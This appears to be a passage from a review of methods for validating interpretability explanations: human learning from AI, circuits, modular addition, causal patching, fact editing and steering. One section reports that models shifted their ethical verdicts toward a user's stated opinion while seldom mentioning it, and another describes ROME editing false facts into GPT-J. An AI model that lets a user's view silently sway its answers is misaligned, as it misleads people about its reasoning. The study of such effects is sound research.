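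The researchers paid the flowchart group according to how closely it followed the flowchart and the other group according to its score, so some of the difference in agreement may reflect the payments. The flowchart group's higher scores are harder to explain this way, because it earned no bonus for them.

A fourth experiment compared the flowcharts with practice and feedback. After each game, people in the feedback group learned whether their first move was on the best path, and had to wait before continuing if it wasn't. Across 440 people and all three versions, the median score was 20.10 with a flowchart and 14.25 with feedback. Again, the flowchart gave no significant advantage when the largest amounts were at the bottom.

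The amounts changed from game to game, so the benefit extended to new cases of the same game. But the flowchart was available throughout, and the experiments didn't test whether people could still use the strategy without it. They might have followed the instructions without learning them.

The format of an explanation also affects whether people can use it. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, judged the earlier flowcharts very tedious to follow and found that people understood step-by-step instructions more easily. Instructions that their algorithm produced significantly improved how well people planned a road trip and chose a mortgage.

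### Seeing what a network sees in the eye

Neural networks can often tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but ophthalmologists normally can't. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tested whether doctors could learn this skill from a network.

The researchers trained a network to classify photographs of healthy eyes as male or female. It scored 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of new images, using a measure where guessing gives 0.5. They then examined the network with two kinds of visualization. One highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to the network's answer, and the other alters an image so that the network classifies it more strongly as male or female. The researchers formed 14 hypotheses from these pictures, such as that men's retinas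 have more prominent blood vessels.

They tested the hypotheses by measuring photographs the network had not trained on. Nine of the 14 differences appeared in a set of 100 images, and five of those nine appeared again in a separate set of 400. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and junctions, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was darker.

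The researchers then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Before training, each person saw 100 pairs of images and tried to pick the male eye in each. Both groups were right about 52% of the time, no better than guessing. The training took about 15 minutes and consisted of an illustrated presentation followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback. On a second 100-pair test, the ophthalmologists did significantly better, with a very large effect size of 2.63.

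The tests gave no feedback, so people could not have learned the answers by taking the first one. But they could have learned something from the 50 practice pairs even without the presentation. No group did only the practice, so we don't know how much the written explanation contributed.

This study measured whether people got better at the task, not whether they copied the network. An answer counted as correct if it matched the patient's actual sex, even if the network would have got it wrong. The researchers also confirmed their hypotheses on photographs rather than on the network. The results therefore support the claim that male and female retinas differ in these ways, but they are weaker evidence that the network relies on the same differences. Delavari and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the visualizations as inspiration for hypotheses rather than precise information about how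 the network decides.

The procedure could discard a correct explanation of the network. Suppose the network wrongly treats a bright optic disc as a sign of a male eye. That would help explain its mistakes, but the researchers would reject the hypothesis that male eyes have brighter optic discs when they measured real eyes. An experimenter could test whether people had learned how the network classifies eyes by comparing their answers with the network's on images it gets wrong.

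### Learning from exposure alone

People can also learn from a model without an explanation of how it works. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Strong Go programs became publicly available in 2017, and players began to study with them.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning:

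quality = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's best move − chance after the player's move)

The quality of players' moves had changed little over the previous 66 years, but it rose clearly after the new programs appeared. Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Estimated quality rose by about 0.6 percentage points for ordinary moves and 1.1 points for the moves that first departed from a known sequence. These new moves had been noticeably worse than ordinary ones, but the gap almost disappeared.

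Some of the improvement could come from memorizing the programs' moves. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, describe a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program similar to AlphaGo's successor, and suggest that people copy the program's solutions. But Shin and colleagues found several signs that players did more than copy:

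- Quality still rose when they left out the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice.
- It rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have reached a new sequence by move 21.
- It rose for moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's recommendation, when a memorized sequence would no longer apply.

None of these checks rules out copying completely. For example, a player might have memorized a good move that another program recommends and KataGo ranks second. Together, though, the checks suggest that players learned something they could apply to new positions.

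The study is observational, so other changes in professional Go could have contributed. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes this less likely. Korean Army players without access to the new software did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

The Go results suggest that expert players can improve by studying a superhuman program's moves, without concept vectors or any other interpretability method. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that such programs are now ubiquitous in serious study. The grandmasters in the chess study also learned from moves and calculations, without a verbal explanation. Interpretability contributed only the choice of examples, and only a comparison with other examples could show whether that choice mattered.

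### People as recipients

When a person learns from an explanation, this shows that the explanation is readable and that humans can learn its content, which teaching another model can't show. Telling a person to give "a lack answer" probably wouldn't make their answers shorter, and lists of random numbers wouldn't make them fond of owls. People can also describe what they have learned, as the grandmasters did when they mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another.

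But people's prior knowledge affects what they learn. A grandmaster can see AlphaZero's move and work out why it is strong, even if the researchers have misunderstood how the program selected it. A beginner might learn nothing from the same example, but that wouldn't show that the concept was wrong. Prior knowledge was less of a problem in the retinal study because neither the ophthalmologists nor the other participants could do the task at first.

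Experts are also scarce and have limited time. Each chess puzzle took so much analysis that Schut and colleagues used only four per concept at each stage. They gave each player different concepts to test more of them, so the result for any one concept depends on about eight answers from one person. Tiredness may have affected the later answers.

Recruiting from the general public allows larger samples but creates other problems. In the flowchart experiment where all levels had the same range of amounts, sessions averaged 51 minutes. The researchers excluded 30 of the 149 participants for needing four or more attempts to pass a quiz on the instructions. The results therefore apply mainly to people who could understand the instructions fairly quickly.

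An experimenter can reset an AI student to the same saved weights before trying a different explanation. People can't forget the first lesson, so comparing explanations on them requires separate groups or a design that accounts for the order in which they see the explanations. AI students are therefore useful for choosing what to test on people, but results with them don't always hold for people. All 13 chess concepts had passed the test with an AI student, yet the grandmasters failed to improve on five of them.

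## Rebuilding the mechanism from the explanation alone

Grandmasters and language models can fill gaps in an explanation from what they already know. Researchers can avoid this by turning the explanation into code, or into the weights of an untrained network. The recipient then starts with no knowledge of the task, so everything it does has to follow from what they wrote. If it passes the test, that is good evidence that the explanation leaves out nothing the task needs, but the source system may still work in a different way.

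### Curve detectors written by hand

In one early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, ten neurons each respond to curves of a particular orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the weights of the preceding layers produce these responses. The first layer detects short edges at various angles. Later layers combine aligned edges into lines and slight curves, then combine those into full curves. For example, a detector for an arch gets positive weights from detectors for a rising line on its left, a level line at its top and a falling line on its right. The detector for the same curve at another angle has roughly the same pattern of weights, rotated. This repetition leaves about 50 times less to understand than the number of weights suggests.

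To test this account, one of the researchers wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of a blank network without using InceptionV1's weights. The circuit has about 50,000 weights and spans hundreds of neurons in five layers. The team showed both networks computer-drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, and the handwritten neurons responded in roughly the same way as the originals. The handwritten neurons were less robust to colors and textures, which suggests that the explanation leaves out how InceptionV1 handles them.

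The comparison covered only the neurons that the researchers set out to copy. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into many candidate features. Some matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations that no single neuron covered. According to *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), the neurons and the added features are fragments of one continuous representation of orientation. A copy can therefore match each neuron fairly well and still miss the larger structure that the neurons belong to.

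### Extracting programs from small networks

Writing weights by hand takes a lot of expert work. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automated the process for small recurrent networks. These networks read a list one item at a time and carry a vector, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The paper's method, MIPS, searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly and rewrites its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs. To produce a Python program, it then groups the hidden states into clusters, labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers, and looks for short formulas that connect them.

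In a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, enough to represent two bits. One bit was the current digit of the sum and the other was the carry. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the program computes:

new digit = 1 if carry + c + d is odd, otherwise 0

new carry = 1 if carry + c + d is more than 1, otherwise 0

This is how people add on paper, but in binary. Because the explanation is a program, Michaud and colleagues could also use a verification tool to prove that it adds any binary numbers correctly, not just those in the test set.

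MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had dropped tasks that no network learned perfectly, so the 30 failures occurred during program extraction. Some failures occurred because the networks, such as those that output which number has occurred most often, represented continuous quantities that don't fall into clusters. In other cases, a few wrong entries in the extracted tables prevented the search from finding a formula.

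For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo example inputs and outputs and asked it to write the programs. It solved 30 tasks, including 19 that MIPS also solved. GPT-4 never saw the networks, so its programs are not evidence of how the networks work, yet they pass the same test as the MIPS programs. A MIPS program should be taken more seriously as an explanation because MIPS derived it from the network's hidden states, but the score doesn't reflect this difference.

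Two programs extracted from networks for the same task can differ greatly in how much they explain. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, MIPS without its simplification step produced a program with starting values such as 198, −11 and 483, and rules such as "next b = b − c − d − e + x + 480". With simplification, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them up. Both programs always give the right total, but a reader would struggle to see why the first one does.

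### Programs inside language models

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced parts of language models with programs. They recorded every attention head's pattern on simple stories and had another language model write Python programs to predict the patterns from the text. For each head, they then picked the best-matching program from the whole collection.

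Replacing a quarter of the attention heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% even when they replaced no more than a tenth of the heads, so the choice of program matters.

A second control, which deleted heads instead of replacing them with programs, gave less favorable results. The researchers replaced the best-matched heads first, and many of these attend mainly to the first token and contribute little. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them did. On question-answering tests, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same results until they had been applied to about a third of TinyLlama's heads, or half of GPT-2's. The programs were clearly better than deletion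 for heads later in the order, and in GPT-2 and Llama-3B they gave better perplexity at every level tested.

A program can also match a head well without capturing anything particular to that head. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best program was one the language model had written for a different head. A program also determines only which tokens a head attends to. The head's original weights still determine what information it copies from those tokens, and the rest of the model is unchanged, so this recipient starts with much of the original model's knowledge.

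### Three ways to add

Addition modulo a number works like a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues reported how a small network performs addition modulo 113. It represents each number as a position on several circles, and scores every possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/p

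where a and b are the numbers to add, p is the modulus, and k is a whole number that differs from term to term. If p is prime and k is not a multiple of p, the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct answer.

With p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5, the sum is 8, one more than 7, so the answer should be 1.

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
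| a + b − c | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The correct answer, 1, has the highest score, but the scores for 0 and 2 are fairly close. Adding a second term with k = 2 raises the score for 1 to 2.00 and lowers the scores for 0 and 2 to 0.40. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five terms.

A lookup table gives the same answers as the cosine formula for every possible input, without any trigonometry. For modulus 7, the table has 49 entries, and the entry in row 3, column 5 is 1. No test based on answers alone can distinguish the table from the formula, so the table would pass such a test even though it is a false explanation of the network.

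The table is at least easy to distrust, because it is long and contains no general rule. A harder case comes from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, who found two compact methods in trained networks. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. The Clock method adds the angles of a and b, which requires multiplying their coordinates. The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. The scores for one circle are:

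Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the same for every c, so it changes the size of the scores but not which answer scores highest. With modulus 7, the pairs 4 and 4, 3 and 5, and 2 and 6 all have the answer 1. The Clock method gives that answer a score of 1.00 each time, while the Pizza method gives it 1.00, 0.62 and 0.22. The last score is low because 2 and 6 are almost opposite on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the center, where the slices are hard to tell apart.

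Zhong and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59. One with ordinary attention learned the Clock method. Another, whose attention gave every token the same fixed weight, learned the Pizza method. Both networks were always right, so the researchers had to tell them apart by looking at the scores and how they changed with the inputs. When they isolated one circle at a time in the second network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula 75%. If nobody had thought of the Pizza method, 75% might have seemed like decent support for the Clock method, which was the wrong explanation for that network.

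Other networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the rest placed them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' methods for future study.

Whether Clock and Pizza count as different algorithms depends on how detailed the explanation is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that networks of both types carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. An explanation at that level could be true of both networks, but a more detailed one that mentions midpoints could be true only of the Pizza network.

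### Matching the network at every step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a stricter standard, under which an explanation has to match the network at each intermediate step as well as in its final output. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. A function α translates the network's activations into the explanation's terms, and another function, γ, translates them back. The explanation must then satisfy four axioms at every step:

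| Axiom | What the researchers run | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Component equivalence | One step of the explanation, starting from the network's own translated state | The network's state after that step |
| Prefix equivalence | The explanation from the beginning up to that step | The network's state after that step |
| Component replaceability | The network, with that one step replaced by the explanation's | The network's normal output |
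| Prefix replaceability | The network, with every step up to that one replaced | The network's normal output |

Exact agreement on every input would be too much to ask, so each axiom allows an error rate, ε. Prefix equivalence, for example, requires that

Pr[α(network's state after step i) = explanation's state after step i] ≥ 1 − ε

The researchers estimate ε by counting mismatches on test inputs and report the upper end of a confidence interval.

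In the modular addition example, the Clock explanation implies that the network computes cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) partway through. In a Pizza network, the corresponding values also depend on the difference between a and b. A strict comparison at that step would therefore reject the Clock explanation of a Pizza network, even though the explanation predicts every answer correctly.

Palumbo and colleagues also tested the axioms on a network they had trained to solve logic puzzles. Each puzzle has ten conditions, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", on up to five variables, and the network must decide whether any combination of true and false values meets all ten. According to their explanation, the first part of the network reads the conditions. In the second part, 34 neurons respond to puzzles that particular combinations of values solve, and the network answers "yes" if any of these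 neurons is active enough.

They wrote two versions of the second part. In the simple version, each neuron has a list of combinations and becomes active if any combination on the list solves the puzzle. The detailed version uses small decision trees, which allow exceptions.

| Share of puzzles with an error | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
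| Final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple version reproduced the network's answers better but was much worse at predicting what happened inside it. A test of outputs alone would have favored the less accurate account of the neurons. An explanation can be wrong about several neurons and still give the right answer, because a single active neuron is enough for a "yes".

Both versions also describe each neuron as either active or inactive. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as active if its value was above 0.5, but when they put the explanation's results back into the network, they had to set active neurons to 2. Without this boost, the simple version changed 13.5% of the network's answers and the detailed one 24.9%. The network's answers evidently depend on how strongly the neurons respond, which the explanation leaves out.

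The two prefix axioms are meant to catch errors that build up from one step to the next. To show this, the researchers made the explanation's first step misread 1% of the conditions at random. The component tests of the later steps gave the same results as before, because each starts from the network's own state. In the prefix test, the error rate in the final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues had supported their account of modular addition with evidence similar to the component tests, but none like the prefix tests.

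### How a wrong explanation can still pass

When Palumbo and colleagues applied all four axioms to that account, the result depended on what they counted as a match. The network's continuous values never agree exactly with the explanation's. For the middle step, they treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on the remaining steps of both the network and the explanation. By this rule, the explanation matched on every test input. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the error rate was 100%. The more lenient rule probably couldn't distinguish Clock from Pizza, because multiplying the cosine terms by positive factors doesn't change which answer scores highest.

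The choice of α and γ can also hide the fact that an explanation is false. Suppose someone explains the addition network as a lookup table that finds the answer in the first step and passes it along unchanged. Their α could take the network's activations after any step and run the rest of the network on them. This always produces the correct answer, which is what the lookup table holds at that step. Their γ could turn an answer such as 1 into the activations for the question 1 + 0. The lookup table would then satisfy all four axioms, because the translation performs the computation that the explanation was supposed to describe. The relabelled NLA in Denamganaï's proof relies on a similar freedom, because its reconstructor undoes the false wording before using it.

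Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest restricting the translations, for example to linear functions. If a network computes 1/x where the explanation has x, a translation that takes reciprocals can hide the difference, but a linear one can't. However, a strict limit could exclude sound explanations. The researchers' own translations for the logic puzzles were not linear, because they used thresholds and a search for the closest match.

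The number of steps matters too. If an analyst treats the whole network as a single step, the axioms compare only inputs and outputs, and the lookup table passes without any clever translation. In a network with parallel branches, a wrong account of one branch may not affect the output if another branch does the same job and compensates. Replacing several branches at once would expose the error, but Palumbo and colleagues have not found an efficient way to test all the combinations.

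They describe two more axioms, which they have not tested and which resemble the handwritten curve detectors. Both require a compiler, a program that would turn the explanation back into a neural network. The weaker axiom requires this network to have the same architecture as the original, and the stronger one requires it to have the same weights too. Requiring identical weights may be too strict because, as Michaud and colleagues note, a network's weights can change in many ways without affecting its behavior. A correct explanation could fail just because the compiler stored the same quantities in a different order.

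## Ablation, patching and steering inside the original model

A network built from an explanation can match the source system's answers while working differently, as the lookup table does for modular addition. Researchers can test for this difference more directly by experimenting on the source system.

Ablation tests whether the model needs a component. Patching tests whether an activation carries the information that distinguishes two runs, and steering tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behavior.

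Ablation, patching and steering intervene directly on the model the claim is about, which transfer tests do not. But they don't necessarily show that anyone can use the explanation, because suppressing a feature produces the same output whether the feature is labeled "Texas" or "feature 4,127".

### Swapping Texas for California

The Dallas example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to know whether Claude 3.5 Haiku works out Texas before answering "Austin" or has memorized the answer.

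Single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates Haiku's computation with 30 million features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. They then graphed how these features influence one another on this prompt. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The researchers concluded that Haiku reasons in two steps here, although it also uses a shortcut.

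The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself, setting each to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is more forceful than removing it. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and Haiku answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku no longer answered with a capital.

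The swap is a more specific test. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, because Dallas was still in the prompt. Other swaps also worked, but some that injected a place other than a US state needed a stronger intervention.

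Šekrst and Geld treat this experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation, with the reservation that the features belong to the replacement model. But the answer "Sacramento" comes from Haiku, so a replacement that misrepresented Haiku would tend to predict effects that didn't occur. Lindsey and colleagues also put most weight on the final output, because their procedure fixes the activations in the earlier layers, and some of the effects they measured there were bound to agree with the graph. They chose the labels and groups before running these tests, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results. But the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes.

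### Backup components

In a typical ablation experiment, researchers run a model on many prompts, replace the output of one component, and measure how much worse the model does. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output (mean ablation), or its output on a different prompt (resample ablation).

One much-studied task uses GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The model reads that Mary and John went to the store, followed by "John gave a bottle of milk to", and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues proposed that it finds the two names, detects which one is repeated, and outputs the other. They identified 26 attention heads that do this. Among them, inhibition heads signal which name to avoid, and name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

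When researchers ablate the main name movers, other heads that normally contribute little start copying the name instead. An experimenter who removed a name mover and saw only a small drop in performance might therefore wrongly conclude that it did little. McGrath and colleagues, cited in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), found such backup behavior in large language models too.

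A large drop after ablation is better evidence than a small one because it shows that the model's performance depended on the component under those conditions. A small drop may mean only that backup components compensated for the loss. Ablating the suspected backups at the same time can help distinguish this from a case where the model wasn't using the component, provided the researchers know where the backups are.

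### Circuits that lose the model's mistakes

Ablation can also test a whole explanation. A circuit is a set of components that supposedly performs a task, and researchers test it by ablating everything else. If the model still gives the right answers, they count the circuit as faithful.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether such circuits also reproduce the model's mistakes. They split the prompts by whether the full model answers correctly, then counted how often the circuit gives the model's answer in each group. The table shows the mean-ablation results for the task with the two names. People found the manual circuit, and three automated methods found the others.

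| Circuit | Right answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two possible answers, so a circuit that fails to reproduce one of GPT-2's errors gives the right name. The manual circuit, which is meant to explain GPT-2, is better at the task than GPT-2 and is right on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong.

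The usual tests don't detect this because GPT-2 made only 884 errors in 100,000 prompts. A common measure compares how strongly the circuit and the model prefer the right name on average. The manual circuit scores 0.956 on this measure, where 1 is a perfect match.

The researchers also tested a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, and larger models on science questions and subtraction, with more mixed results. On the Python task, one automated circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers. Some of the gaps between right answers and errors arose because models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer. In one test on science questions, a circuit for Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 80.0% of the right answers and 54.9% of the errors, but only 46.7% of the right answers that were as close as the errors. On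 the names task, the gap remained when the right answers and errors were equally close.

Raising the weight on errors to half the total in the search for a circuit increased the share of errors that the ACDC method's circuits reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered their agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by searching for attention heads that the manual circuit had left out and adding 63 combinations of a head and a position in the text. On new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reached 41.3% at most, so the improvement did not come just from making the circuit bigger.

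Some of the added heads read the object in the sentence, such as the bone in "gave a bone to", which the original explanation had left out. For the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced, the researchers replaced only the information these heads took from the object with information from "snack". The circuit then gave the right name in 107 cases. In many of these cases, the object had affected the answer by changing the signal from the inhibition heads. An account that mentions only the names can't explain these mistakes.

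According to Zhang and colleagues, a circuit must reproduce the model's errors to be the model's mechanism, but reproducing them doesn't prove that it is.

### Patching through an unused pathway

Activation patching asks what information a component carries. To find where a model stores the location of a landmark, a researcher can follow three steps:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component.
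2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component seems to carry the landmark's location. But a component can carry many kinds of information at once, so researchers often patch only one direction within it. Let v be a vector of length 1 in that direction. The patched activation is

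patched = original + (v · saved − v · original) v

Patching along a direction v replaces the activation's component along v with a saved value and leaves the rest unchanged. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the output in exactly the expected way even when the model does not normally use that direction.

They illustrate the problem with a network that repeats its input. It turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so the output equals the third.

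Suppose we run the network on 3 and patch in the direction that combines the first two hidden values equally, using a run on 5. The hidden values change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as if the input were 5. The third value normally carries the input, but it is still 3. The output changed because the first value differed between the two runs, and patching along this direction turned that difference into a change in the second value, which is normally inactive. This makes the direction seem to carry the input.

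Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They patched between sentences that differed only in which name came first, trying to make the wrong name more likely than the right one. They used an optimization method to find the single direction with the strongest effect in each of two locations. The first was a layer of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the second was the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer. In the table, 0% means that the right name's lead over the wrong one did not change, 100% that it disappeared, and more than 100% that it reversed.

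| What the researchers patched | Layer of neurons | Main stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |
| The best single direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the layer of neurons had a large effect, although replacing the whole layer had none of the intended effect. Most of the direction's effect also vanished when the researchers removed the part of it that the rest of the network ignores. Removing that part should have made little difference if the direction really carried the information, and in the main stream it did make little difference. Researchers can therefore check any direction they find by replacing the whole layer and by removing the ignored part, and patching in the main stream passed both checks.

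Whether such a direction is an illusion depends partly on how we describe the network. Makelov and colleagues point out that in the three-value example, a different choice of axes would make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. They argue that changing the axes is a less plausible defense of the direction in a real model, because it would mean mixing the activations of separate components. They also consider it unlikely that almost every such layer would contain a pair of hidden signals that happen to cancel out.

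### Where a fact is and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that the best place to change a fact in a model is where patching indicates the fact is stored. The tests used 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

Causal tracing is a form of patching used to locate a fact inside a model. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The experimenters then restore the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers where this raises the probability of "Seattle" again seem to hold the fact.

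They then edited each fact with ROME, a method that slightly changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. An edit's success was almost unrelated to where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the method's usual target, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

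One reason is that the edits worked at nearly every layer. On average, they achieved 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing results did predict success on that task, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

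Later that year, Makelov and colleagues proposed an explanation for the discrepancy. They showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit. Such an edit can therefore work by opening a normally unused pathway. On this account, a successful edit shows that a layer can override a fact, but not that the model stores the fact there. This weakens a common form of validation, in which researchers locate a behavior, edit the location, and take the change as confirmation.

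### Close activations, different behavior

Patching copies an activation exactly, while some other methods only approximate the activation that the model would have had under other circumstances. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* that a closer approximation may not produce more similar behavior.

The researchers gave two models, Gemma-4-E4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, descriptions of ethical conflicts and asked whether the writer of each one was in the wrong. In one condition, the prompt also said that the user thought the writer was in the wrong. This lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and DeepSeek's from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the models seldom mentioned the user's opinion. In samples of 500 responses from each model, the researchers found explicit references to it in 4 of Gemma's and 113 of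 DeepSeek's.

Two responses to the same prompt can differ by chance, so the researchers held the response fixed. They fed the same written response to the model after each version of the prompt and compared the probabilities it gave to each next token. They then trained a small network to edit the activations at a middle layer, so that a model reading one version of the prompt would behave as if it had read the other. One version of the network learned to match the target activations, and another learned to match the target probabilities. The researchers scored both by

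recovery = 1 − (difference from target probabilities after editing) / (difference without editing)

For DeepSeek, the network trained on activations came closer to the target activations but recovered only 20.4% of the behavior, compared with 47.8% for the one trained on probabilities. For Gemma, matching the activations could make recovery negative, meaning the edited model's behavior was further from the target than the unedited model's.

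The comparison favors the second network, because it was trained on the measure of success and could edit more of the prompt. But this advantage can't easily explain a negative score. A likelier reason is that the usual distance between two activations counts every direction equally, while the later layers respond strongly to some directions and not at all to others. The score for natural language autoencoders uses the same kind of distance, so a high score does not guarantee that the rebuilt activation would have the same effects as the original.

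Im and colleagues used their editing network only as a source of hypotheses. They hypothesized from its results that much of the suggestion's influence passed through the question at the end of the prompt and through tokens with little meaning, such as spaces and punctuation. To test this, they patched real activations at those positions in the original models, which recovered 16.2% of the behavior in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek, considerably more than patching the same number of random tokens. Those positions carry part of the influence, but the experiment leaves most of it unexplained.

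### Steering compared with prompting

To steer a model towards a concept such as baseball, a researcher can average its activations on texts about baseball, subtract the average on other texts, and add the difference to the activations while the model generates text. Adding a small multiple of the difference has no visible effect, but with a large multiple the output no longer addresses the user's request.

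*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with others, including asking for the concept in the prompt, using 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. The concepts were automatically generated labels for sparse autoencoder features, taken from a public database. For each concept, the steered model answered ordinary requests, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2. As in Hewitt and colleagues' test of complex behaviors, the score combines ratings for the concept, the user's request and fluency. *AxBench* also tested how well each method detects the concept in a text, where guessing would score 0.5.

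| Method | Detecting the concept | Producing the concept (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to do both) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was by far the best way to produce a concept. The linear probe, a direction trained only to recognize the concept, was among the best detectors but one of the worst at steering. This shows that a direction can detect a concept very well without being a good way to make the model write about it.

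*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a training method that brought steering substantially closer to prompting. Steering trained this way also continued to suppress concepts under attacks that defeated instructions in the prompt. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that most sparse autoencoder features either respond to a concept in the input or affect the output, and that few do both. Choosing features by their effect on the output nearly tripled steering scores.

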